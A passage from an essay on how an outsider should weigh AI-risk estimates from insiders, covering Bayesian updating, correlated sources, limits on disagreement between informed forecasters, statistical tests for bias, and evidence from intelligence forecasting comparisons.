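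People can also become steadily more worried for a time without being biased. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if it exists, is big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign, in which case the risk rises to 10%. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely to arrive and likely to be harmless is in a similar position. With the same numbers, they should expect to become more worried as AI advances, but only from 8% to 10%. A rise to 50% would require evidence about how dangerous advanced AI is, not just evidence that it is coming.

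### Why colleagues can all be high together

The averaging rule applies across questions rather than across people. If 500 inspectors hear the same detector ring at one boiler, all 500 should say 50%. None of them needs to say 1.2% to balance the others, because the low estimates come from the other boilers, where all 500 hear silence.

Arieli and Babichenko (2022), in *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs*, worked out exactly how unanimous a group can be. Suppose everyone starts from a prior μ and ends at either a low estimate *a* or a high estimate *b*. The share of people at *b* must then average

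(μ − *a*)*b* / ((*b* − *a*)μ)

over the cases in which the event happens, and

(μ − *a*)(1 − *b*) / ((*b* − *a*)(1 − μ))

over the cases in which it does not. For the boilers, these formulas give 90% and 10%. There is no other restriction, so the share in any one case can be anything from nobody to everybody. If each inspector has a separate detector, about 90% of them will be worried at every cracked boiler. If they share one, either all of them are worried or none are.

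A listener who hears the same number from several people therefore needs to find out how many separate signals they had. If two inspectors share a detector and it rings, the chance that the boiler is cracked is 50%. If they have separate detectors and both ring, the chance is 90%, because both ring at 81 of the 100 cracked boilers and at 9 of the 900 sound ones.

Most real cases lie between these two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the precision and value of information from dependent sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. If *n* people's errors are equally large and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, their average is as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred employees are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and adding more employees can never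 raise that number above five. If many employees of one company are alarmed by the same internal test, an outsider should treat their estimates as little more than one report of that test.

### How far apart two informed people can be

So far the insider has known everything that the outsider knows. In practice each may know something that the other does not, which leaves room for larger disagreements. Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory predictions*, found the exact limit for two people who would reach the same conclusions from the same information. If *g* is a gap of more than 50 percentage points, written as a fraction, the chance that their estimates differ by *g* or more is at most

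2(1 − *g*) / (2 − *g*)

Burdzy and Pitman proved that the limit falls to 1 − *g* if one person knows everything the other knows. They also conjectured a limit of 2*g*(1 − *g*) for two people whose estimates are statistically independent, meaning that neither estimate helps predict the other. Cichomski and Petrov (2022) proved the conjecture in *A combinatorial proof of the Burdzy–Pitman conjecture*.

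| Gap of at least | One knows all that the other knows | Each may have private information | Estimates are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 40% | 57.1% | 48% |
| 80 points | 20% | 33.3% | 32% |
| 90 points | 10% | 18.2% | 18% |

No such limit applies to gaps of 50 points or less. If one person knows only that an event has a 50% chance and the other learns whether it will happen, their estimates will always be 50 points apart.

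Most disputes about AI risk involve gaps smaller than that, but private information may still not explain them, because the largest disagreements require a prior near 50%. Burdzy and Pitman also showed that with a prior of *p*, the average gap between two people's estimates is at most 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is just under 2 points when *p* is 1%. At that prior, a gap of 20 points or more can occur at most 9.9% of the time. The average gap is largest when one person learns the truth and the other learns nothing. Similarly, Arieli and Babichenko found that opinions in a whole population vary most when half the people learn the truth and the other half learn nothing.

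Large gaps become much easier to explain when there are more people. According to Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, the chance that some two of *n* people differ by *g* or more can be as high as *n*(1 − *g*)/(2 − *g*), until it reaches 100%. With eleven people, a gap of 90 points can occur every time. Here is one way for that to happen, with an event that has a 50% prior and with the roles handed out at random:

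| | People at 0% | People at 10% | People at 90% | People at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Event does not happen | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The event happens after one in ten estimates of 10%, so the people who give that estimate are calibrated, and so is everyone else. Yet the highest and lowest estimates are always 90 points apart. With 101 people, everyone could be calibrated even if the highest and lowest estimates were always 99 points apart. Hundreds of researchers have estimated AI risk, so the gap between their highest and lowest estimates shows very little about whether anyone is biased.

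Arieli and colleagues ask more generally which patterns of estimates a common prior allows. For two people, they use a condition that Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera published in 1995. Suppose an insider says 20% on one set of 100 questions and an outsider says 1% on a set of 100 questions that may overlap with it. If both are calibrated, 20 of the events in the insider's set happen, but only one in the outsider's set does. At least 19 of the insider's 20 must therefore be outside the outsider's set, so the outsider must have given an estimate other than 1% on at least 19 of the insider's questions. A pattern of estimates is possible if and only if it passes every check of this kind, in both directions and for every choice of the two sets.

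With three or more people, checking each pair is not enough. Arieli and colleagues imagine a middleman trading tickets that pay £1 if the event happens. Each forecaster buys or sells at a price equal to their own estimate, so they expect to break even. A pattern of estimates is possible only if no trading plan guarantees the middleman a profit on average. For example, two forecasters could have independent estimates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, but three could not. With three, a middleman who sold to those above two thirds and bought from those below one third would gain at least 11 pence per round on average.

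These checks need a record of many questions. As Arieli and Babichenko note, Molavi showed in 2021 that any single set of estimates in a population could come from Bayesians with a common prior. So nobody can prove bias from estimates of the risk of human extinction alone, however far apart they are.

### How far to move on hearing 20%

An outsider whose own estimate is 1% hears someone say 20% and does not know whether the speaker is informed or biased. Suppose half of all speakers are informed. They say 20% in 5% of cases, the maximum, *p*/*a*, and 0% in the rest. The other half are biased and say 20% equally often whether or not a catastrophe is coming. The table covers 4,000 cases, 40 of which end in catastrophe, with one speaker per case.

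| | Biased speakers say 20% half the time | Biased speakers say 20% in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Informed speakers who say 20% | 100, with 20 catastrophes | 100, with 20 catastrophes |
| Biased speakers who say 20% | 1,000, with 10 catastrophes | 100, with 1 catastrophe |
| All who say 20% | 1,100, with 30 catastrophes | 200, with 21 catastrophes |
| Outsider's new estimate | 2.7% | 10.5% |

The outsider should move to about 2.7% if biased speakers say 20% half the time, and to about 10.5% if they say it as rarely as informed speakers do. The two cases differ only in how often biased speakers, who have no evidence, say 20%. Informed speakers are equally common and equally well informed in both.

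Calm speakers should also change the outsider's estimate. If biased speakers say 20% half the time, the remaining 2,900 speakers include only 10 who speak before a catastrophe, so hearing one of them should lower the outsider's estimate from 1% to about 0.34%. An outsider who raises their estimate after every alarm but never lowers it after a reassurance will overestimate the risk.

More speakers give the outsider more reason to update only if their biases are unrelated. Suppose three people say 20%, and the informed ones all rely on the same signal. If any biased speakers among them choose their numbers independently, each with a 50% chance of saying 20%, the outsider should move to about 11.7%. If the three are either all informed or all biased, because they share evidence or a workplace culture, the second and third speakers add nothing, and the outsider should stay at 2.7%. In both cases,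 the outsider should never go above 20%, however many more speakers agree, because the shared signal supports no more than that.

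## Can bias be detected without knowing what a forecaster knows?

An outsider who hears someone put AI risk at 20% would know how far to revise their own estimate if they could tell whether the speaker was informed or biased. The direct way to tell is to judge what the speaker's evidence supports, but this is impossible when the evidence is private. Researchers have developed four tests that use only forecasts and, in some cases, outcomes.

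### Changing one's mind without becoming surer

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of some AI disaster at 10%, and over the following year revises this to 40%, 15%, 50% and finally 20%. Each revision may have had a good reason, but after four large changes the forecaster is less sure of the outcome than at the start. This pattern gives us reason to suspect bias, and *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a way to test for it.

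They measure movement by squaring each change and adding up the squares:

0.30² + 0.25² + 0.35² + 0.30² = 0.365

Uncertainty is measured as *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. The forecaster's uncertainty was 0.09 at the start and 0.16 at the end, so the reduction in uncertainty was −0.07.

For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the evidence. The boiler inspector, for example, starts at 10%. A ring moves the estimate to 50%, a movement of 0.16, and silence moves it to 1.2%, a movement of 0.008. The average movement, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.035. The inspector's uncertainty falls from 0.090 to an average of 0.055, also a reduction of 0.035.

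The proof is short. When an estimate changes from *p* to *q*, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

A Bayesian's next estimate equals the current one on average, so *p* − *q* averages zero, and so does the whole expression. The expression is positive when an estimate moves back towards 50%, the point of maximum uncertainty, as the forecaster's did when it went from 10% to 40% and from 15% to 50%. In effect, the test measures how strongly someone's estimates tend to move back towards 50%.

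This argument holds whatever the evidence was. An insider who sees secret test results may change their mind often and by a lot, but should on average become more certain in proportion. Someone who overreacts to every headline may change their mind just as much without gaining as much certainty.

However, a single series proves little. A Bayesian who starts at 10% has an expected movement of at most 0.09, and the forecaster's 0.365 is four times that. But some series move much more than average, and the limit on expected movement alone allows a Bayesian up to a 25% chance of moving that much (0.09/0.365). Augenblick and Rabin calculate that if a single series starts at 10% and continues until the truth is known, its movement must exceed 1.64 to reject the hypothesis that the forecaster is Bayesian at the usual 5% level. That would take 19 changes of 30 percentage points each.

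It is even harder to show that someone's beliefs move too little. A politician might be sure to win an election unless they make a gaffe. Each quiet day makes victory slightly more likely, so a rational observer's estimate can climb from 50% to 100% in tiny steps whose squares sum to almost zero. Someone whose fear of an AI disaster fades slightly with each quiet year could be just as rational.

Over many series, lucky and unlucky runs average out. In simulations of forecasters who moderately overreacted, the test detected the bias 10% of the time with 10 series and 62% of the time with 100.

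Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to 593,218 estimates of 291 geopolitical events. The estimates came from 3,408 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies. They moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Careless reporting is unlikely to explain the excess, since volunteers would have had to make typical errors of about 13 percentage points when their true belief was 50%. The excess was also a stable trait. Among volunteers who gave an above-average number of estimates, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

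Other sources came closer to the Bayesian standard. Win probabilities from an algorithm on the baseball site FanGraphs moved 7% too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, or about 1% excluding the smallest trades.

The test misses a lot. A forecaster who starts from an unreasonable prior but updates it consistently can pass, and so can one who ignores a piece of evidence. If someone says 99% every year, their estimate never moves and their uncertainty never falls, so nothing looks wrong until the outcome is known. Noise can also look like bias, because random changes in an estimate add movement without reducing uncertainty.

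Opposite errors can also cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. The Betfair prices looked almost right overall partly because they moved too much early in games and too little later.

Finally, the test works only on probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a Bayesian could produce any series of expected values, because a small chance of a very extreme value can justify any change. The test can therefore detect bias in a forecaster whose probability of artificial general intelligence arriving by 2030 keeps jumping, but not in one whose expected arrival date does.

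### What scores show about bias and information

Once questions have answers, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimates and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower scores are better. A method that Murphy published in 1973 splits the score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

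The calculation starts by grouping all the questions on which a forecaster gave the same estimate. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's estimate and how often the events in that group happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between the frequency in each group and the overall frequency, so it is high when a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. The last term depends only on the questions and is 0.090 for the boilers.

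| | Estimates | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Townsman | Always 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Alarmed townsman | Always 30% | 0.040 | 0 | 0.130 |
| Inspector | 50% after a ring, 1.2% after silence | 0 | 0.035 | 0.055 |
| Biased inspector | 75% after a ring, 1.2% after silence | 0.011 | 0.035 | 0.066 |
| Noisy inspector | 25% or 75% at random after a ring, 1.2% after silence | 0.011 | 0.035 | 0.066 |

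Private information raises resolution, and bias raises calibration error. The alarmed townsman has a bias and no information, so he scores worst. The biased inspector has both, but still scores better than the unbiased townsman. An outsider who knew this inspector's bias could read every 75% forecast as 50% and get the full benefit of the detector. So even if an alarmed insider were shown to be biased, the insider might still know something useful.

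A forecaster can be well calibrated and still reason badly. Augenblick and Rabin describe one who forgets all earlier evidence and responds correctly to only the latest signal. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but fails the movement test badly, because their estimates never settle.

### Predicting what other people will say

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes because they know it is a large, historic city in the state. Those who say no probably know this too, but also know that the capital is Harrisburg. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to identify the better answer without looking it up. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people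 predicted.

One of their examples works out neatly with 21 people. Everyone knows that 20 of them would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 14 would if it were not. Before consulting their own memories, they all think there is a 7 in 12 chance that it is the capital. In fact it is not, so 14 say yes and 7 say no. Bayes' rule then gives the following:

| Answer | People | Confidence in own answer | Predicted number saying yes |
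|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14 | 67% | 18 |
| No | 7 | 83% | 15 |

On average, people predict 17 yes votes, but only 14 people say yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular. Those who say no expect to be outvoted 15 to 6, but are still 83% sure they are right. They have already allowed for whatever makes "yes" popular, so they must have further evidence.

Votes and confidence alone could not have settled the question. In a second example from Prelec and colleagues, about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, the split of votes and levels of confidence are the same, but "yes" is correct. The two cases can be told apart because people in the second predict only about 9 yes votes on average.

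Across 490 real questions, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It also helped with pricing art, where shared knowledge misled the majority. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each tends to guess low when unsure, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once per voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. A median estimate of AI risk could be too low for the same reason, if many forecasters start from the rarity of catastrophes and each has different worrying evidence.

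Knowing that one holds a minority view is only weak evidence of being well informed. A forecaster who puts the risk at 20% and correctly predicts that most experts will say 5% or less has probably considered the usual arguments for a low estimate, but a crank also knows that most people disagree. The surprisingly popular answer is guaranteed to be the best one only if people share a common prior and know how the answers would vary with the truth. If worried and calm forecasters interpret the same evidence differently, an unexpectedly large number of worried people may reflect only how common their interpretation is. Published surveys of AI risk also make other people's answers easier to predict, which leaves less room for surprise.

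Prelec's earlier method, the Bayesian truth serum, uses the same two questions to reward honesty. People earn points for predicting others' answers accurately and for giving an answer that is more popular than the group predicted. Under the method's assumptions, telling the truth gives the best expected score. This could discourage an insider from exaggerating a risk for marketing or playing it down for the press, but it would not detect bias in what the insider sincerely believes.

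*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses predictions of other people's estimates for questions that nobody can answer soon, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Forecasters with good records are divided into two groups, and each person is rewarded for coming close to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and reason well should then do the same. In a test on questions that did have answers, this method produced estimates as accurate as those of people rewarded for matching the outcomes, and both kinds of reward led to more accurate estimates than having no such incentive. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommends the method for existential risks, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

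Reciprocal scoring can penalise forecasters for using private information. Karger and colleagues imagine a forecaster who has read a relevant article in an uncommon language. If the other group has not seen it, she will score better by ignoring it. Their solution is to use large groups that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But adding more outsiders would not help them discover a company's secret test result. An insider who believes the probability is 20%, but expects the other group's median to be 1%, would score best by answering 1%. The method also does not correct a bias that both groups share.

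### Separating bias from noise

The biased inspector always overestimates the risk after a ring and the noisy one is right on average, but their scores are identical. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that can tell such people apart.

They illustrate it with forecasters who must estimate the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should say 25%. One who learns the result of the first toss should say 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails. The informed forecaster's estimates have a variance of 0.0625, which equals their covariance with the outcome, so all the variation is information.

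Another forecaster hears the results of two tosses and believes that both count, when only one does, and so says 0% or 100%. The variance of the forecasts rises to 0.1875, but their covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625, so the remaining 0.125 is noise. A third forecaster learns the first toss but believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and so says 0% or 60%. These forecasts are biased because they average 30% instead of 25%.

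For real questions, the model assumes that each event has a hidden total of evidence, *Z\**, and happens if that total is above zero. The forecaster acts on an imperfect reading of it, *Z*. Then:

- bias = mean of *Z* − mean of *Z\**
- information = covariance of *Z* and *Z\**
- noise = variance of *Z* − information

The model sets the variance of *Z\** at 1, so information runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. It also assumes that forecasters do not notice their own bias and noise, since they would otherwise correct for them.

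Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project's questions about changes to the status quo, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. About a fifth of the changes happened. The project had named its most accurate 2% of forecasters each year superforecasters and put them in teams together. On 140 questions, 30 days before the answers were known, they compared with untrained individuals as follows:

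| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

A bias of 0.36 would by itself raise the average estimate from about 20% to 32%. The superforecasters' estimated bias is slightly negative, but uncertain enough that it could be zero. In the model, lower noise accounts for about half of their advantage, lower bias for a third, and better information for a sixth. When the project trained people working alone to avoid common biases, their noise changed most, falling from 0.91 to 0.70. Their bias hardly fell, from 0.46 to 0.45.

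An extreme AI risk estimate may therefore come from random error rather than private information or bias. Such errors push estimates too far from the base rate, so one person's 20% could be noise. Noise explains a gap between the averages of two large groups much less well. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averaging improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, which leaves shared bias in place.

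About ten days before questions closed, even the superforecasters showed bias. Their average estimate fell below the frequency of change, and they became more biased than ordinary trained teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were answering 0% too early to try to win the tournament. On a question about catastrophe, rounding a small chance down to zero would be a serious error.

The model describes groups, not individuals, and assumes that a group's bias, information and noise are the same for every question. If insiders were right about the speed of AI progress but too worried about its danger, the model would produce a single estimate of their bias that fitted neither subject. The model's estimate of noise may also include systematic effects that it omits.

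### How much data AI risk supplies

Detecting bias in forecasts of rare events takes a long record. If a forecaster gives each of 14 unrelated events a 20% chance, and those estimates are accurate, the chance that none of the events happens is about 4%. If none did happen, that would be fairly good evidence that the estimates are too high. With estimates of 1%, similar evidence would require about 300 events, none of which happened. The bias, information and noise model needs many forecasters as well as many questions. Satopää and colleagues had 87 to 191 questions for each comparison, with typically 50 to 120 people per group answering each one.

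The movement test can begin before any outcomes are known, but Augenblick and Rabin advise against using it until total movement reaches at least 3. A series that starts at 10% and continues until the truth is known contributes 0.09 on average, so the test needs about 34 such series, or about 300 if they start at 1%. A rise from 5% to 10%, roughly like Carlsmith's, contributes only 0.0025, so reaching 3 would take 1,200 changes of that size. Collecting estimates of the same risk from many people helps less than it seems to, because those people all react to the same news.

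Questions about the speed of AI progress can supply this much data. Test scores and release dates become known within months, and forecasters often revise their probabilities for them, just as they revise their AI timelines. These data could show fairly quickly whether a forecaster overreacts to news about speed or always expects progress too soon.

Bias is harder to detect in forecasts of danger than in forecasts of the speed of AI progress. Forecasts of security breaches or failed safety tests can be checked, and a forecaster who regularly overestimated such harms would deserve less trust about larger ones. But a good record on these questions would be only indirect evidence of accuracy about catastrophe, and a good record on speed would be weaker evidence still.

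Asking people to predict one another's answers is the only one of these methods that can be applied to forecasts of extinction itself, and one large survey would supply enough data. However, the method cannot show who is right unless the forecasters share a prior.

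## Do forecasters with secret information do better?

Intelligence forecasting provides the best-measured comparison between private information and forecasting skill. In 2013 and 2014, people with and without access to American secrets forecast the same world events, and researchers scored both groups.

The forecasters with access to secret information used the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network from 2010. They used points instead of money to trade shares, each worth a fixed number of points if a particular event happened, such as North Korea testing a nuclear weapon by a given date. A share trading at 60% of that value implied a 60% chance of the event. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts there. The forecasters without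 access were the volunteers of the Good Judgment Project, who had only public sources.

### Where the 30% figure came from

In November 2013, David Ignatius wrote in a Washington Post column, *More Chatter Than Needed*, that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst who could read intercepted messages. His source was an unnamed participant in the project. The following April, The Washington Times (2014), citing the broadcaster NPR, reported that the best 1% of volunteers had beaten people with classified information by 30%. Karvetski (2021) still credited superforecasters with an advantage of over 30% in *Superforecasters*, a white paper for the company that grew out of the project.

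The evidence usually cited for the figure is an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. Goldstein managed the forecasting tournament at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. His team compared the classified market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.23 for the market and 0.15 for the project's best method, a difference of 34.7% before rounding.

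This study cannot be the main source of the newspaper column, because fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius wrote it, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of the company Good Judgment point out. He may have seen results from the previous year, but they do not know whether he did.

Goldstein's team tested superforecasters only as part of a larger pool, in which ordinary volunteers far outnumbered them. The score of 0.15 is for that whole pool. In a 2017 paper, the project's own researchers mistakenly cited the study as proof that superforecasters had beaten analysts by roughly 30%.

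### How the same volunteers lost, drew and won

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research re-examined the evidence and found that the volunteers' result depended on how the project combined their forecasts. A plain average of their forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market. When the volunteers traded in a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts. They beat the analysts by a wide margin only when an algorithm combined their forecasts.

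That algorithm took the latest forecasts from selected volunteers and gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and promising psychological test results. It then pushed the combined estimate towards 0% or 100%. Goldstein's team chose the algorithm after seeing the scores, which makes it look a little better than it was, but several of the project's other methods came within 2% of its accuracy.

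Pushing an average estimate towards 0% or 100% can help because averaging doesn't add together the evidence that each person holds. If an event has a prior of 50%, and two people each have a separate piece of evidence that justifies 75%, their average is 75%. But each piece of evidence triples the odds, so someone who had both should say 90%. The algorithm makes up some of that difference. It might have done the same for the analysts, but nobody has published a test of it on their forecasts.

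The fairest way to test whether secrets help is to compare the market of analysts with access to secrets to the market of amateurs. Both used the same trading rule, so the comparison isn't distorted by the rule, which alone can change the result. In an experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that markets using this rule were more accurate than markets in which people traded directly with each other. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a later article by Leech and Yagudin for IFP, puts the amateurs 10% ahead in the comparison of analysts and amateurs. The difference was not statistically significant, so access to secrets gave the analysts no measurable advantage.

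Secret information may still have given the analysts an advantage that other weaknesses cancelled out. Few people can join a classified market, and prices are less reliable when there is little trading. In a reply to the Arb review, the researcher Christian Ruhl added that analysts chose their own questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. He also suspects that analysts trusted some information too much because it was secret, a habit that experiments have found in other people.

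Aggregation probably doesn't fully explain the 34.7% either. The following year, the project ran a market for superforecasters only, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that it was about as accurate as the winning algorithm. This suggests that very skilled outsiders could have beaten the analysts' market without an algorithm. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a similar estimate, that superforecasters beat the volunteers' market by about as much as the project beat the analysts' market. However, a market of the best 2% of outsiders has an unfair advantage over one open to any analyst who wanted to join. The agencies could also have selected their own best forecasters, and nobody knows how well those forecasters would have done.

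Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compare good forecasters with domain experts. Only one compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, on questions about infectious disease, and the forecasters were about 3% more accurate. Experts who also had forecasting experience did best. The reviewers think expertise may matter more in a technical field such as machine learning, but they are only 40% confident in this.

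### What a classified report adds

Analysts mostly write reports, and few trade in markets. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) tested both on the same events. The study used 99 forecasts from 41 reports, each report giving the joint view of leading analysts from several agencies. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts who had not written the reports read them and judged what probability each forecast implied.

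These implied probabilities missed the outcome by 41.6 percentage points on average, and the classified market missed by 30.2. Both sides had access to secret information, so it can't explain the gap. More recent news explains little of it. The readers still missed by 39.4 points after adjusting their interpretations for recent events, and the market's lead was smallest on the questions it received longest after the report came out.

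The psychologist David Mandel, who works for Canada's defence research agency, doubted that the reports were to blame. In *Too soon to tell* (2019), he argued that the readers had let their own opinions colour their interpretations. He also scored those opinions, which the readers had given before and after reading each report:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Classified prediction market | 0.188 |
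| Readers' own view before reading | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own view after reading | 0.150 |

Five people working alone had matched a market of thousands, so it is hard to credit the market's success to the wisdom of crowds. Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that two forecasts of the same events will resemble each other anyway. If someone guessed Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copied the figures perfectly from a weather website, the guesses would still resemble the copied figures. By comparing each reader's interpretations with the other readers' opinions, Lehner and Stastny estimated that personal views accounted for only about 12% of the variation. They added that they had set out to judge the reports as readers understood them.

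The readers' own forecasts are better evidence of the value of secrets than this dispute is. After they read a classified report, their average score improved by 23%, from 0.194 to 0.150 (lower is better). The report may not have caused this improvement, since their forecasts became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a split that could easily be chance. The five readers' average scores also ranged from 0.145 to 0.362. Although they did not all answer the same questions, a range that wide suggests that differences between readers affected accuracy more than reading the report did.

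Readers' forecasts improved more often when they rejected a report's conclusion than when they moved towards it. One reader started at 60%, took the report to imply 75%, and then moved down to 25%. Of the 37 moves away from what the report implied, 32 were improvements, compared with 72 of the 153 moves towards it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a report's evidence and reasoning can be useful even when its forecast should be ignored. An outsider who hears only an AI insider's "20%" doesn't get that evidence or reasoning.

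Access to secret information didn't prevent bias. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, but the market's average estimate was about 35% and the reports implied about 43%. Of 15 events that the market gave a probability of around 70%, four happened. Stastny and Lehner had no firm explanation, though their impression was that the questions were unusually hard. The way they found the questions may have contributed, because analysts write about things that might go wrong, and a warning can make an event seem more likely than it is.

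### Cautious analysts in Canada

A much larger record gives a better impression of analysts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. This unit attached numbers to its forecasts, so nobody had to guess what its reports meant. In 94% of cases the analysts were on the right side of 50%. Their average Brier score was 0.074, made up as follows:

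0.074 = 0.016 calibration error − 0.182 resolution + 0.240 uncertainty

The resolution term means that the forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. In Philip Tetlock's earlier research, the best political experts' forecasts explained about 20%.

The analysts' calibration error was small and came mainly from underconfidence, meaning that their estimates were too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes removed most of it by moving every estimate away from 50%, so that 75% became 90% and 25% became 10%. The analysts were more underconfident on hard questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. In the magazine Policy Options, Mandel attributed this to accountability, since analysts who expect to be blamed for mistakes will avoid sounding sure. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that training analysts to beware of overconfidence could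 make underconfidence worse.

For an unlikely event, an underconfident estimate is too high. When the Canadian analysts said 25%, they should have said about 10%, and in the American market, events given around 30% happened 11% of the time. So both groups with secret access, one timid and the other apparently alarmist, overstated the chance of unlikely events. An AI company employee who says 10% because 1% sounds reckless would be making the same error. But none of these events was remotely like human extinction, so the pattern may not apply to it.

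The Canadian record shows that people with secret information can forecast well, but it doesn't show that the secrets helped, because no outsiders answered the same questions. One of the published examples gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months, and a newspaper reader might have said much the same. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study by Mandel and Barnes, scored 2,013 forecasts from a further set of reports. These were also accurate and underconfident, and easy topics did not appear to be the main reason for the accuracy. That answers part of the objection, but testing whether the secrets helped would require outsiders' forecasts of the same events.

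Such comparisons are rare because most agencies do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, a gap Mandel and Irwin (2021) describe in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. The American prediction market lost its funding in 2020, and one official told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited it.

### When a secret is worth having

Secret information sometimes helps forecasters a great deal. From early December 2021, US intelligence warned of a notable and later a very high risk that Russia would invade Ukraine. According to IFP, the estimate on the public forecasting site Metaculus did not pass 50% until mid-February, days before the invasion. Russia was preparing to invade while denying that it would, and spies and satellites can detect preparations. One success can't show that the agencies were better calibrated, but it suggests that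 they have an advantage when there are hidden preparations to find. Many questions in forecasting tournaments depend instead on choices that nobody has made yet, so there is no secret information about those choices to collect.

The evidence suggests that secret access helps forecasters little on a typical geopolitical question but a lot on the few that a hidden fact nearly settles. On the rest, skill and a good method of combining forecasts seem to help more. This fits the error model that Satopää and colleagues applied to the Good Judgment Project, in which superforecasters' advantage came more from low noise than from better information. An AI insider's access is therefore a weak reason to accept a high risk estimate, unless the insider can say which hidden fact supports it.

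Staff at AI companies create the thing they are forecasting, whereas intelligence analysts, as Mandel and Barnes stress, neither make policy nor intervene in events. An AI company's employees decide what to train and when to release it, which should make them unusually good at forecasting the speed of their own company's progress. It helps much less with forecasting danger, because nobody at the company has decided whether a future system will escape control. Employees' power to intervene also makes their forecasts harder to score. If a warning leads colleagues to fix a fault and prevent a disaster, the warning looks like a false alarm.

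An AI company's secrets also mostly concern that one company, while an intelligence agency collects secrets about many countries. Suppose five equally risky AI developers together create a 5% chance of catastrophe, or about one percentage point each. An employee then discovers that their own company's systems are twice as dangerous as everyone thought. The total risk rises to about 6% if the fault is unique to that company, but to about 10% if all five build their systems the same way. To know which figure is right, the employee would need to know what the other four companies have found, but they have no inside information about those companies.

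## Did AI experts know more than superforecasters?

AI researchers outside the leading companies have little private information, but they have expertise that takes years to acquire. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute compared their forecasts with those of superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October, just before ChatGPT came out. Both groups estimated the same risks, including those from AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and could earn money by persuading each other.

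### Who took part and what they forecast

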